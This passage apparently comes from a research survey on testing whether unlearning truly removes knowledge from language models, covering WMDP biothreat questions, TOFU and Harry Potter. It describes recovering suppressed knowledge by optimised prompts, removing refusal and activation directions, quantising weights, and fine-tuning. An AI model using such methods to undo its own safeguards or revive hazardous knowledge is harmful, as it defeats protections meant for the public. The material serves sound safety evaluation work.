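The search could make the model produce sentences it had never seen, but only with prompts at least as long as the sentences. Forcing random tokens took roughly five prompt tokens per output token. At that rate, a 100-token prompt could produce only about 20 random tokens, or about 300 bits. The rate comes from another model, and a better search might improve on it, but it suggests that the prompt for the RMU model could in practice carry far less than 1,500 bits.

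A high ratio is therefore good evidence of stored knowledge, with one known exception. A model given a short prompt to count from 1 to 1,000 can produce a long text by applying a rule, without having memorised that text.

A low ratio doesn't show that the model has lost the knowledge, partly because no search is guaranteed to find the shortest prompt. When the researchers replaced their usual search with random trial and error on the same model, the share of famous quotes with a ratio above 1 fell from 48% to 35%. The ratio also measures recall of exact wording, not knowledge of the content. Paraphrased versions of the quotes had an average ratio of only 0.68. Nor can the ratio detect short facts. If "1948" is a single token, no prompt can be shorter, so the ratio can't exceed 1.

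The ratio has revealed memorised text in unlearned models that simpler tests missed. After 16 steps of gradient ascent on part of TOFU, a model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, yet a considerable share of them still had ratios above 1. For the Harry Potter model, the share of tested texts with ratios above 1 fell only from 57% to 50%. An instruction not to give famous quotes, which leaves the weights unchanged, stopped a model from quoting when asked, but all five quotes tested kept ratios above 1.

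Feng and colleagues applied the ratio to written answers to WMDP's biology questions. The median fell from 2.50 for the original model to 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO. On the chemistry questions, which neither method had targeted, RMU left the median at 1.67. So RMU seems to make the targeted answers in particular harder to extract. But the question stays in the input without counting towards the prompt's length, and it may help the model produce the answer. A median of 1.25 is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation than it would be for a text produced by the optimised tokens alone.

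### What a positive result needs

If a search recovers supposedly unlearned knowledge, the tester needs four controls before she can attribute the answers to the model:

- She should run the same search, with the same effort, on a reference model. If its accuracy also rises from 30% to 54%, the result says nothing about stored knowledge. If it stays near 30%, the search has brought out something that only the unlearned model holds. For WMDP, which has no reference model, searching for wrong answers as well as right ones is a partial substitute.
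- She should score the prompt only on questions that the search did not use, and check that their answers can't be guessed from the others. A simple statistical model trained on the questions used in the search can reveal how many answers are guessable, as it did for Zhong and colleagues.
- She should limit how much information the prompt can carry, which rules out free vectors optimised for each answer, and report the limit next to the number of bits in the recovered answers. For long texts, the compression ratio does this automatically.
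- She should score the answers in several formats, including written replies, and give the results separately. An average of 53.9% and 26.3% would hide the fact that the prompt works in one format and barely in the other.

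## Evidence from inside the model

Prompts affect a model only through its input, but a tester who has the weights can also search the activations for the answer while the model processes a question, or change the activations or weights and see whether the answer comes back. In one widely studied unlearned model, such changes recovered nearly all of the knowledge, even though reading the activations suggested it was gone.

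### Reading and intervening

Two kinds of test can help show whether a model that refuses to say when the WHO was founded still holds the answer, 1948. A reading test searches the model's layers for signs of the year. If 1948 appears in a middle layer but not in the reply, the model computed the answer and then suppressed it. An intervention disables a part of the model that may be blocking the answer, and the tester then repeats the question. If the model now gives 1948, it already held the year, unless the intervention itself supplied it.

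Both kinds of test depend on a rule of information theory. As before, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning and Y for the true answer. Let T be anything a tester does with those weights without having access to the answer. Then

I(T(U(θ)); Y) ≤ I(U(θ); Y)

Processing the weights cannot add information about the year, so if T reveals the year, the weights contained it. They may still contain it even if T reveals nothing, because T may have missed where it is stored or destroyed it during processing.

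The rule does not apply if T uses the answer or the original model, which holds the answer. Some of the most striking recoveries used the original model, so it matters whether the knowledge could have come from that model.

### One model under six tests

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, the source of the 53.9% recovery with an optimised prompt, also describes several tests of the internals of the same RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For comparison, the researchers trained one more version with NPO and another with DPO. They used DPO as ordinary safety training, teaching the model to prefer stock refusals over correct answers to questions about the forbidden biology.

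They read the layers with a technique called the logit lens, which takes the activations from a middle layer and puts them through the model's output step, as if no further layers followed. This shows which answer letter the model would have given at that point. In the original model, the right answers become readable at layer 19 of 32.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. As usual with WMDP, the most probable letter counts as the answer. The reading test figure is for the best layer.

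| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading the layers | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised prompt | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing selected weights | – | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing activation directions | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on five forget-set examples | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

The paper gives two figures for the accuracy of answers read from the DPO model's layers, 48.2% in its table and 56% in its text, and the latest version still has both. Either is far above chance, so the refusal-trained model was clearly still computing many of the answers before suppressing them.

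With RMU, reading answers from the model's best internal layer gave a score of 31.8%, barely more than the 29.9% it scored on ordinary questions. Both results suggested that the knowledge was gone. But when the researchers removed certain directions from the activations, the score rose to 64.7%, slightly above that of the original model.

An activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and a direction is a fixed pattern across them. Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activation follows that pattern. RMU pushes activations on forbidden topics towards one random direction, so it makes sense that removing a direction can undo it. Doing this in just the three layers that RMU had changed was enough to recover everything. The model's MMLU score stayed at about 57%, so it had not simply become better at multiple-choice tests.

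Readings of a model's layers can be misleading. The layers of the two models suggested that RMU had removed the knowledge and DPO had only hidden it, but removing directions restored all of the RMU model's lost accuracy and about 62% of the DPO model's.

### Could the interventions have supplied the answers?

The directions came from comparing the unlearned models with the original, which holds the knowledge, so in principle they could carry some of that knowledge themselves. This is unlikely to explain much of the recovery, because the same few directions were used for all the questions and the intervention only removed something from each activation.

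A further experiment makes it less likely still. The researchers found directions using only the unlearned RMU model, so the original model could not have contributed anything. Removing these directions raised the unlearned model's accuracy to between 52.5% and 54.6%, which is less than the full recovery but still more than 20 points above the score for ordinary questions.

Removing weights is harder to judge because the choice of which ones to delete can itself carry information. The researchers deleted 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, 2.0% of the NPO model's and 2.4% of the DPO model's. Choosing 0.9% of seven billion weights could encode about 500 million bits, far more than the roughly 2,550 bits in the complete answer key. The researchers used the forget set to choose the weights, so the test doesn't strictly meet the condition that the tester has no access to the answers. But they did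 not search for weights whose deletion produced particular answers, so the choice probably contained very little of the answer key.

The five training examples came from the forget set, but they could hardly have taught the model hundreds of other answers.

### When an intervention fails

NPO withstood most of the tests in the table better than DPO or RMU, and none of those tests raised its accuracy above 47.4%, which the researchers see as a sign of deeper unlearning. But training on ten examples from the retain set raised the NPO model's accuracy to 52.7%, and a thousand examples restored it fully, so the model had probably kept the knowledge. Its resistance to the other tests may partly reflect general damage, since it had lost six points on MMLU. The researchers also adapted their prompt search to RMU, and an equal effort against NPO might have recovered more.

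An intervention can also fail to recover knowledge because it breaks the model. Removing directions from an NPO model lowered its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 32.7% to 23.4%, but it also lowered its MMLU score from 55.2% to 25.6%, about what blind guessing would give. The lower cybersecurity score therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because the model could no longer answer questions of any kind. A gentler version of the same intervention left the MMLU score intact and raised the cybersecurity score to 35.0%.

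The amount recovered also depends on the format of the questions. One variant of direction removal raised the RMU model's score to 53.7% when the questions had the markers that chat software puts around a user's message, but only to 34.1% without them. Testing only the plain format would have missed most of what this intervention could recover.

### Why a reading can miss stored knowledge

A model's activations contain only what it has computed from the current text, while its weights contain everything it could compute from any text. For example, nobody could find the WHO's founding year in the activations of a model processing a soup recipe, even though its weights may hold that year.

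RMU's effect relies on this difference, whether or not its inventors intended that. On forbidden topics, RMU disturbs the activations, which keeps the later layers from working out the answer. The answer therefore can't be read from those layers, even though the weights that would have produced it may be almost unchanged. The DPO model apparently still computed much of the answer and suppressed it near the end, which is why the answer could be read from its layers.

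This also weakens the evidence from Jang and colleagues, who found nothing useful when they probed an RMU model. RMU models can pass tests of this kind while still holding the knowledge, so s is close to 1 here too.

### What a probe can learn by itself

The logit lens uses the model's own output step and needs no training, so it cannot learn the answers. But it misses information stored in a form the output step cannot use. A trained probe can find such information, but it may also learn the answers from its training data.

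A linear probe's high accuracy on its training questions doesn't show whether the model still holds the knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, such a probe has 4,096 adjustable weights for each answer option, one for every number in a layer's activations. That is more than the number of WMDP biology questions, so a probe trained on all of them can almost always fit every answer, even with a shuffled answer key.

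As with optimised prompts, the tester has to score the probe on questions it was not trained on, and even then the probe may rely on patterns in the answers. The best control is to train the same probe on a reference model's activations. If it does equally well there, its accuracy comes from information in the question or from such patterns, and the unlearned model need not hold the knowledge. If no reference model exists, a copy of the model with random weights is a weaker substitute.

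*Suppression is not Deletion*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, shows why the choice of control matters. The researchers studied models that write computer code. Developers may want such a model to forget ways of using a software library that became outdated when the library changed. The researchers applied four unlearning methods, then trained linear probes to tell outdated usage from current usage. After every method, the probes did about as well as on the original model.

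This match is good evidence that unlearning left the signal intact, but it does not show whether the signal is knowledge about the library. The names of outdated and current commands may differ in ways that a probe could detect even in a model that had never encountered the library. The researchers also found that a little further training brought the outdated usage back, in two model families and for two libraries. This makes it more likely that the unlearned models still held the knowledge, as long as the extra training did not teach the outdated usage afresh.

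### Removing the refusals

Interventions can also test directly whether refusals are hiding the knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls its refusals. If an unlearned model still holds the knowledge and only refuses to give it, removing this direction should bring the answers back.

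In 2026, a researcher tried this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The researcher first checked that removing the direction stopped the refusals, since otherwise a failure to recover the answers would not show that the knowledge was gone. Only the version unlearned with ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU, passed this check. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%.

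Removing the refusal direction did not raise the unlearned model's biology accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out an increase of more than 1.4 points. The researcher also removed random directions and a matched control direction, constructed in the same way as the refusal direction, with no effect. If accuracy had risen, these controls would have shown whether the increase was specific to the refusal direction.

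The other five versions did not allow a fair test. In the RMU model, removing the direction stopped only some of the refusals. The IDK+AP model had already stopped refusing harmful requests, so there was nothing to remove. The remaining three produced text too garbled to judge.

The ILU-RMU model had kept much of the knowledge, even though it still could not answer once it stopped refusing. When the researcher removed a different direction, one that separated the unlearned model from the original on forget-set text, accuracy rose from 34.3% to 57.9%. Matched and random controls again had no effect. Something other than refusal had kept the model from answering, so the first result alone would have been misleading evidence of removal.

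The same intervention raised the RMU model from 28.0% to 53.9% and the IDK+AP model from 34.9% to 42.1%. An NPO model rose from 26.6% to 56.4% but still wrote incoherent text, so it is unclear what it had recovered.

The researcher also read a small sample of written answers that had changed from wrong to right. For the RMU and ILU-RMU models, the reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40% to 47% of cases. This may reflect the models more than the intervention, because the figure was only 60% to 63% for questions they had answered correctly throughout. The rise in accuracy still shows that the weights held information about the right options, but someone who wanted usable explanations would get fewer than the scores suggest.

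Another 2026 experiment tested LUNAR, an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on forgotten topics so that the model says it doesn't know. Interventions inside the model restored answers that it had stopped giving after LUNAR was applied.

### Silence with high probabilities

Some researchers have tried to build the difference between silence and forgetting into a standard score. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, train models to forget real people and then take two measurements. One is how often a reply mentions the person by name. The other, EL10, uses the probabilities of up to ten words associated with the person, added up over the first ten steps of a reply:

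EL10 = total probability after unlearning / total probability before unlearning

Mahmood and colleagues call the result instability if the model names the person in more than 5% of its replies. If it names the person less often, they call the result obfuscation when EL10 is above 1 and representation-level attenuation when EL10 is below 1. Their title uses the word "erasure", but they say that the results do not guarantee irreversible deletion.

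The paper's own method, ERUF, finds a direction in the activations that is typical of the person, weakens it, and then trains the model to behave permanently as it does with that direction weakened. The table compares ERUF with two other methods.

| Model and method | Replies naming the person | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ERUF | 1.10% | 0.052 | attenuation |
| Qwen 14B, ERUF | 0.52% | 0.035 | attenuation |
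| Qwen 8B, ERUF | 3.33% | 11.03 | obfuscation |
| Llama 3B, ERUF | 0.00% | 3.06 | obfuscation |
| Llama 8B, ReGLU | 1.52% | 13.13 | obfuscation |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 72.73% | 0.82 | instability |

After ERUF, the small Llama model never names the person, yet words associated with the person are about three times as probable as before. A tester who looked only at the replies would judge that unlearning worked better on this model than on the 8B model.

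A low EL10 is less informative than a high one. EL10 uses the model's output probabilities, so it detects what a single reply would hide but does not measure the hidden layers. ERUF's training also directly lowers the probability of the person's name, and the words EL10 measures can include parts of that name. When Mahmood and colleagues removed that part of the training, EL10 rose from 0.066 to 1.275, enough to change the classification. A low EL10 therefore partly shows that the training lowered the probabilities it was designed to lower.

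ERUF moved the activations in the model's hidden layers 5.9 times as far on questions about the forgotten people as on harmless ones. The ERUF paper interprets this as evidence that the method does more than change the output. It probably does, but RMU also moves activations a long way on forbidden topics, and the knowledge survives. Under adversarial questions, the 8B Llama model still revealed information about the forgotten people 20.15% of the time, down from 63.89% before unlearning. It is fair to call this drop "attenuation", but it is compatible with the knowledge being suppressed rather than removed.

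### Rounding the weights

One intervention uses no questions, no answers and no original model. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory, which they call quantisation. With 4 bits per weight, only 16 different values are available, and the software rounds each weight to one of them. In its simplest form, for a group of weights w and N bits, the rule is

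Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to a multiple of 25, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. If unlearning has changed a weight from 3 to 4, rounding removes the change. With 8 bits, the multiples are about 1.6 apart, and the change survives.

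Most unlearning methods make many small changes to a model's weights, because large ones would damage what the model should keep. Typical learning rates, which control the size of each update, are 10⁻⁵ or lower, compared with 10⁻⁴ or more in ordinary training. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that if quantization rounds most weights to the same values it would have given them before unlearning, the resulting model is practically the same as the quantized original and has the forgotten knowledge again.

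Zhang and colleagues tested this with gradient ascent and NPO. With each method, they protected the retain set either by continuing to train on it ("retain training" in the table) or by keeping the model's predictions on it close to the original model's ("retain matching"). The models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget when run at full precision, and 83% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text.

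| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Reference model | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, retain matching | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, retain matching | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Some full-precision scores are higher elsewhere in the paper (for example, 23.8 instead of 13.0 for gradient ascent with retain matching), but the rise to 75.6 is large either way.

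The reference model never trained on the books, so it serves as a control, which many other tests lack. Its score hardly changed when the researchers rounded its weights, and only models that had once learned the text recovered it, so rounding does not by itself make a model recite Harry Potter.

Changes in the retain-set score support the explanation that rounding reverses the unlearning update. Gradient ascent with retain matching had damaged the model's knowledge of the retain set, lowering the score from 66.9 to 33.7. Rounding the unlearned model raised it to 51.3, almost the same as the original model's score of 50.5 after rounding. Rounding normally makes a model slightly worse, so the increase probably came from undoing the damage along with the forgetting.

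This is stronger evidence of suppression than recovering the knowledge with an optimised prompt or a direction taken from the original model. The rounding rule uses only the unlearned weights, so by the inequality above, any knowledge in the rounded model was already in them. More advanced 4-bit methods, which use some general text to reduce rounding errors, gave nearly the same results on a second dataset of news articles.

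People who download a model often quantise it to run it on cheaper hardware, which could unintentionally restore the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. A developer who tested only the full-precision version would not have expected this.

### Models that survive rounding

The weights may still hold knowledge that doesn't return after rounding. Gradient ascent without protection for the retain set scored 0 on the forget set at every precision, but only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored 0 on the retain set. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares several methods on four measures of forget-set memory after rounding to 4 bits. SimNPO's scores rose on all four, in one case from 0 to 71.27, while RMU's all fell, by 3 to 11 points. Yet removing activation directions had completely restored an RMU model's knowledge. Presumably RMU makes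 larger changes in a few layers, and these survive rounding.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures this directly, as the share of changed weights that moved by at least half a rounding step. Its method concentrates larger changes in selected layers, so more of them survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried higher learning rates on the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set. For gradient ascent with retain matching, the higher rates kept the score for reciting the books at 16.4 after rounding, instead of 75.6. Combined with retain training, however, they cut the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2.

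*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) instead trains the model so that small shifts in its weights do not bring the forgotten answers back. On two datasets, this required perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights. *KUDA* (2026), which presents another recent method, reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits.

These are real improvements for anyone who publishes a model that others will quantise. But a method can survive rounding because its changes are large or stable enough, and a well-made block on the output would have the same properties. Passing a rounding test therefore becomes weaker evidence of removal as developers design their methods to withstand rounding, just as passing a prompt search does when they train against one. For such models, a tester needs an intervention that the training was not designed to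 withstand.

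## Evidence from retraining and from models that never learned the material

Someone who has a model's weights can also train the model further to see whether the forgotten answers come back, a test called relearning. Feng and colleagues consider it the most flexible adversarial test because training can change any weight, while a prompt changes only the input. But because of this flexibility, relearning can easily teach a model the answers the tester is looking for.

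### Relearning speed

Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn the WHO's founding year, and a tester then trains the model on one sentence that contains it. After three weight updates, the model answers "1948". The training may have removed whatever was blocking knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the model the year again, since any capable model can learn a short sentence in a few updates. A reference model that had never seen the year might also need only three. If the reference model needed thirty, the unlearned model must have kept something that made the year easier to learn.

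An earlier finding by Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), gives good reason to expect this difference when an unlearning method only suppresses knowledge. They found that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of what a model can already do, and that more training can quickly revive the hidden ability. A few updates that weaken the wrapper can bring back hundreds of facts at once, including facts the new training text never mentions, whereas a model that has lost those facts would have to learn each of them again.

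Deeb and Roger object that most relearning tests have no reliable baseline. If the knowledge returns after a certain number of updates, a tester can't tell whether that number is low enough to show that the knowledge was hidden. Slow relearning is just as hard to interpret, because some methods are designed to make further training slow or difficult. One of these, RepNoise, adds noise to a model's activations on harmful topics. Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a RepNoise model and eventually matched the accuracy they got by training the original model. A tester who tried only one setting could have missed this.

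The speed of recovery also depends on the format of the training data. Feng and colleagues took an NPO model that had unlearned WMDP's biology from multiple-choice questions and an RMU model that had unlearned it from full texts, and trained each on harmless biology in both formats. The models tended to need fewer examples to recover when the new data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Accuracy returned to about its original level when the model's answer was scored as the most probable letter, but the recovery was much weaker, especially for NPO, when it was scored as the option whose full text was most probable.

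### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's own test avoids counting updates. They train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether other forgotten facts come back:

1. They collect 785 facts that Llama 3 8B mostly knows, chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help with the rest. For example, the release of Pac-Man in 1980 reveals nothing about when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain.
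2. They divide the facts into five groups of 157.
3. They apply an unlearning method to all five groups together, using plain sentences.
4. They train the unlearned model on four of the groups, 628 facts in all, this time as multiple-choice questions.
5. They test it on the 157 facts in the fifth group, which this training did not include.

If the unlearning method put the same kind of block on all 785 facts, training the model on 628 of them should weaken the block on the other 157 too. The training does not supply those 157 answers, so if the model gets far more of them right than it would by guessing, they must already have been in its weights.

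Deeb and Roger express the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies refer to the fifth group. The original model goes through the same retraining so that practice with multiple-choice questions helps both models.

They tried this on three sets of facts from pretraining, the model's original training: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without near-duplicate questions. The unlearning methods were training on random wrong answers, RMU, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. Every recovery rate was at least 88%.

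The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scores 70% after retraining, an 88% recovery rate means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Its advantage over guessing is then still (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 81%, of the original model's.

In one experiment with historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues published, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

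Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could detect hidden knowledge in a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught the model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then applied unlearning to some of the birthdays by training only the second half, which left the first half unchanged. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. In this case, the test detected suppressed knowledge that simple questions would have missed.

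The test could still miss other kinds of hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on 628 facts might leave the other 157 hidden. Deeb and Roger also say the test is unsuitable for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into parts so that learning one doesn't help with the others.

### Invented birthdays

The test is easiest to understand with random birth years. Suppose a developer makes up 785 people, gives each a random birth year, and trains a model on sentences like "Aidan Li was born in 1965." She then unlearns all 785 birth years, retrains the model on 628 of them, and tests it on the remaining 157, including Aidan Li's, with four years to choose from in each question. Because the years are random, learning the 628 can't help the model work out the other 157.

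A model that guesses will get about 39 of the 157 questions right and will rarely get more than 50. Suppose the original model gets 150 right after the same retraining. If the unlearned model gets 140, the recovery rate is 93%, and the birthdays must have stayed in the weights. If it gets 45, the recovery rate is 30%, which guessing could also produce. In that case, the birthdays may be gone, or the retraining may have failed to recover them.

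Deeb and Roger ran this experiment with a control that most relearning studies lack. They took a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. Its highest accuracy was 31.2% (49 of 157). This is a little above chance, possibly because it was the best of many training runs, or because the model learned something about how the wrong options were chosen. If the original model got nearly everything right, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would therefore have a recovery rate of about 31%.

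The recovery rate on the birthdays was high with RMU, so RMU had mostly hidden them. With either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the rate was below 35%, close to what we would expect from a model that never learned the birthdays. But these two methods had failed on all three sets of pretrained facts.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the difference comes from how the model learned the facts. Teaching new facts to an already trained model, as they did with the birthdays, may change it only superficially, and unlearning can then reverse the change. Knowledge from pretraining may be much harder to remove. This explanation is tentative because they tested only one set of added facts. It would also apply to TOFU, where the model learns all the facts in additional training, so unlearning methods may look more thorough there than they would on knowledge from pretraining.

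The birthday result also shows that a small flaw in a dataset can change the outcome. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the birthdays after every unlearning method. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

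### Checking that the facts are independent

Feng and colleagues did a similar check on TOFU, with a less reassuring result. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of TOFU's 200 invented authors, and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. The model then did significantly better on the remaining questions. It had learned nothing about these authors before this training, so there was no hidden knowledge to recover.

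Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to spurious correlations between the questions. GPT-4 invented all the authors, and they may share patterns that a model can learn, such as a link between an author's name and birthplace. The right options may also differ in style from the wrong ones, or the model may have become better at multiple-choice questions. Each author has ten questions, so training on one could directly help with another unless the tester puts all of an author's questions in either the training set or the test set.

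Any of these explanations would make ordinary relearning results on TOFU misleading. If an unlearned model's score rises by 15 points after training on the retain set, a reference model's score might rise by 15 points too. Only a larger rise than the reference model's would suggest that the unlearned model had kept some information about the forgotten authors.

The same objection applies in principle to Deeb and Roger's historical dates, because there is no version of Llama 3 that wasn't trained on text about those events. A model could guess some of the years from its general knowledge of history. But to explain a recovery rate of 88%, such guesses would have to work nearly as well as knowing the dates, which seems very unlikely.

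The source of the training examples also matters. Examples from the retain set would be stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than examples from the forget set, since they should contain none of the forgotten answers. Feng and colleagues cite the RMU model's recovery to 62.4% after training on five examples as relearning on the retain set, but the original table in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* lists the examples as coming from the forget set. With only five examples, though, the source probably makes little difference.

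### Predicting which prompts will work

Testers can't try every prompt, so they might learn more from tests that alter the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* examines this idea on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made with eight methods and taken from different stages of unlearning. The researchers tried five kinds of adversarial prompt on each version, and six tests that change its activations or weights. They optimised each prompt to work for any question, so that a successful prompt would be unlikely to contain the answer.

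The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that the best version from each method answered correctly.

| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt test | Best test that alters the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
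| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

Representation rerouting, which redirects the activations on forbidden topics, scored highest overall for forgetting while staying useful. The most effective prompt raised its accuracy by only two points, so a tester who used only prompts would have judged the unlearning very robust, but altering the model raised accuracy by 40 points. Only TAR withstood these tests reasonably well, but the TAR model had trouble writing fluent text.

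The further training is unlikely to have taught the models the answers. For six of the eight methods, a single update on non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, or over 300 more questions answered correctly. That is far more than a model could learn from one update on papers about something else.

The researchers then asked how well these tests predict whether prompts the tester hasn't thought of will succeed. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of further training recovered at least as much as the best prompt did. To make the comparison harder, they added a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. Further training did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The amount it recovers is a useful, cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit,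 since the private attack recovered more on five models.

Including tests that alter the language model improved prediction in the narrower sense only modestly. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used the results of some tests to predict the success of the best prompt attack, and checked it on unlearning methods left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.77 with four prompt tests as predictors, and 0.83 when the four could include tests that alter the language model. The share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 59% to 69%. For the average prompt attack, the additional tests made no consistent difference.

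Different kinds of prompt attack mostly succeeded and failed on the same models, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97. Several failed attacks on the same model are therefore far from independent evidence that the knowledge was removed.

These results are limited because all the models derive from one Llama model, and eight versions made with the same method are not independent cases. Success at recovering WMDP answers also did not reliably predict results on a different biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Even so, the results are strong evidence against using prompts to stand in for every other context. Further training is a much better choice for a tester who wants one test to represent the worst case, even when users will only ever type prompts. It may overstate the risk from a hosted model, because there may be no prompt that recovers as much as training does.

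### Models trained on filtered data

To learn how a model behaves without the knowledge, researchers need models that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked such documents during the final stage of training and restored those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks.

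The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates and 300 million tokens of training on biothreat-related text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what the best safeguards applied after training could withstand. Methods in the Llama study typically failed within 16 updates. The two studies used different models and training texts, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large fits the idea that suppressed knowledge returns quickly, while a model without the knowledge has to learn it from the new text.

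The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. Their right answers came from the prompt, because the filtering had kept the material out of training. Removing dangerous knowledge may therefore not be enough to make a model safe if it can look things up.

O'Brien and colleagues released both the filtered and the unfiltered models, so a tester can apply an unlearning method to an unfiltered model and compare the result with a filtered one as an approximate reference model for WMDP. The reference is approximate because filters miss some documents and remove harmless ones that contain the listed terms. A filtered model may therefore know less general biology than a model that lacks only the forget set.

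Distillation is another possible way to get a model without the knowledge. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model can therefore learn only what those outputs reveal. If the unlearned model gives 1948 the same probability that a reference model would, the new model cannot learn the WHO's founding year from it. But if the unlearned model avoids 1948, the new model may learn to avoid it too, and would then carry information about the year. The developer would still need to compare the unlearned model's outputs with those of a reference model before relying on distillation.

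### Models built for unlearning

Retraining from scratch for every deletion request is too expensive, so Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, propose building models so that deletion is easy. In their design, called NULLs, some units in each layer are active for every document, and each source also gets its own small selection from a separate pool. Facts that appear in many sources tend to end up in the shared units, while a fact from a single source tends to end up in that source's own units, where training on other sources interferes with it less. To unlearn a source, the developer switches off its units.

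Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of its six million articles as a separate source, and compared it with a model retrained without the target articles. Switching off an article's units sharply lowered the probability of the right answer for facts that the retrained model couldn't predict. The original model kept facts that appeared in several articles or that the retrained model could infer from other articles. Removal should have this result, because a model trained without one article about the WHO would still have whatever knowledge it could learn or infer from the others.

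Another experiment used the seven Harry Potter books as the source. With the books' units switched off, the model matched a model never trained on the books, both on ordinary questions and on the adversarial compression ratio, which compares the length of a text with the length of the shortest prompt that produces it. When trained on part of the books and tested on the rest, the two models improved at about the same rate. An ordinary model unlearned with NPO recovered within ten updates.

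Few unlearning methods have passed such a thorough comparison with a reference model, but in these tests the researchers only switched the units off and removed nothing from the weights. Anyone with the full set of weights, the software and the name of a source can work out which units belong to it and switch them back on. CAP is similar, because the knowledge returns once the developer stops using the small steering model. So even a relearning test whose results match a reference model can miss stored knowledge if the tester doesn't know that units have been switched off.

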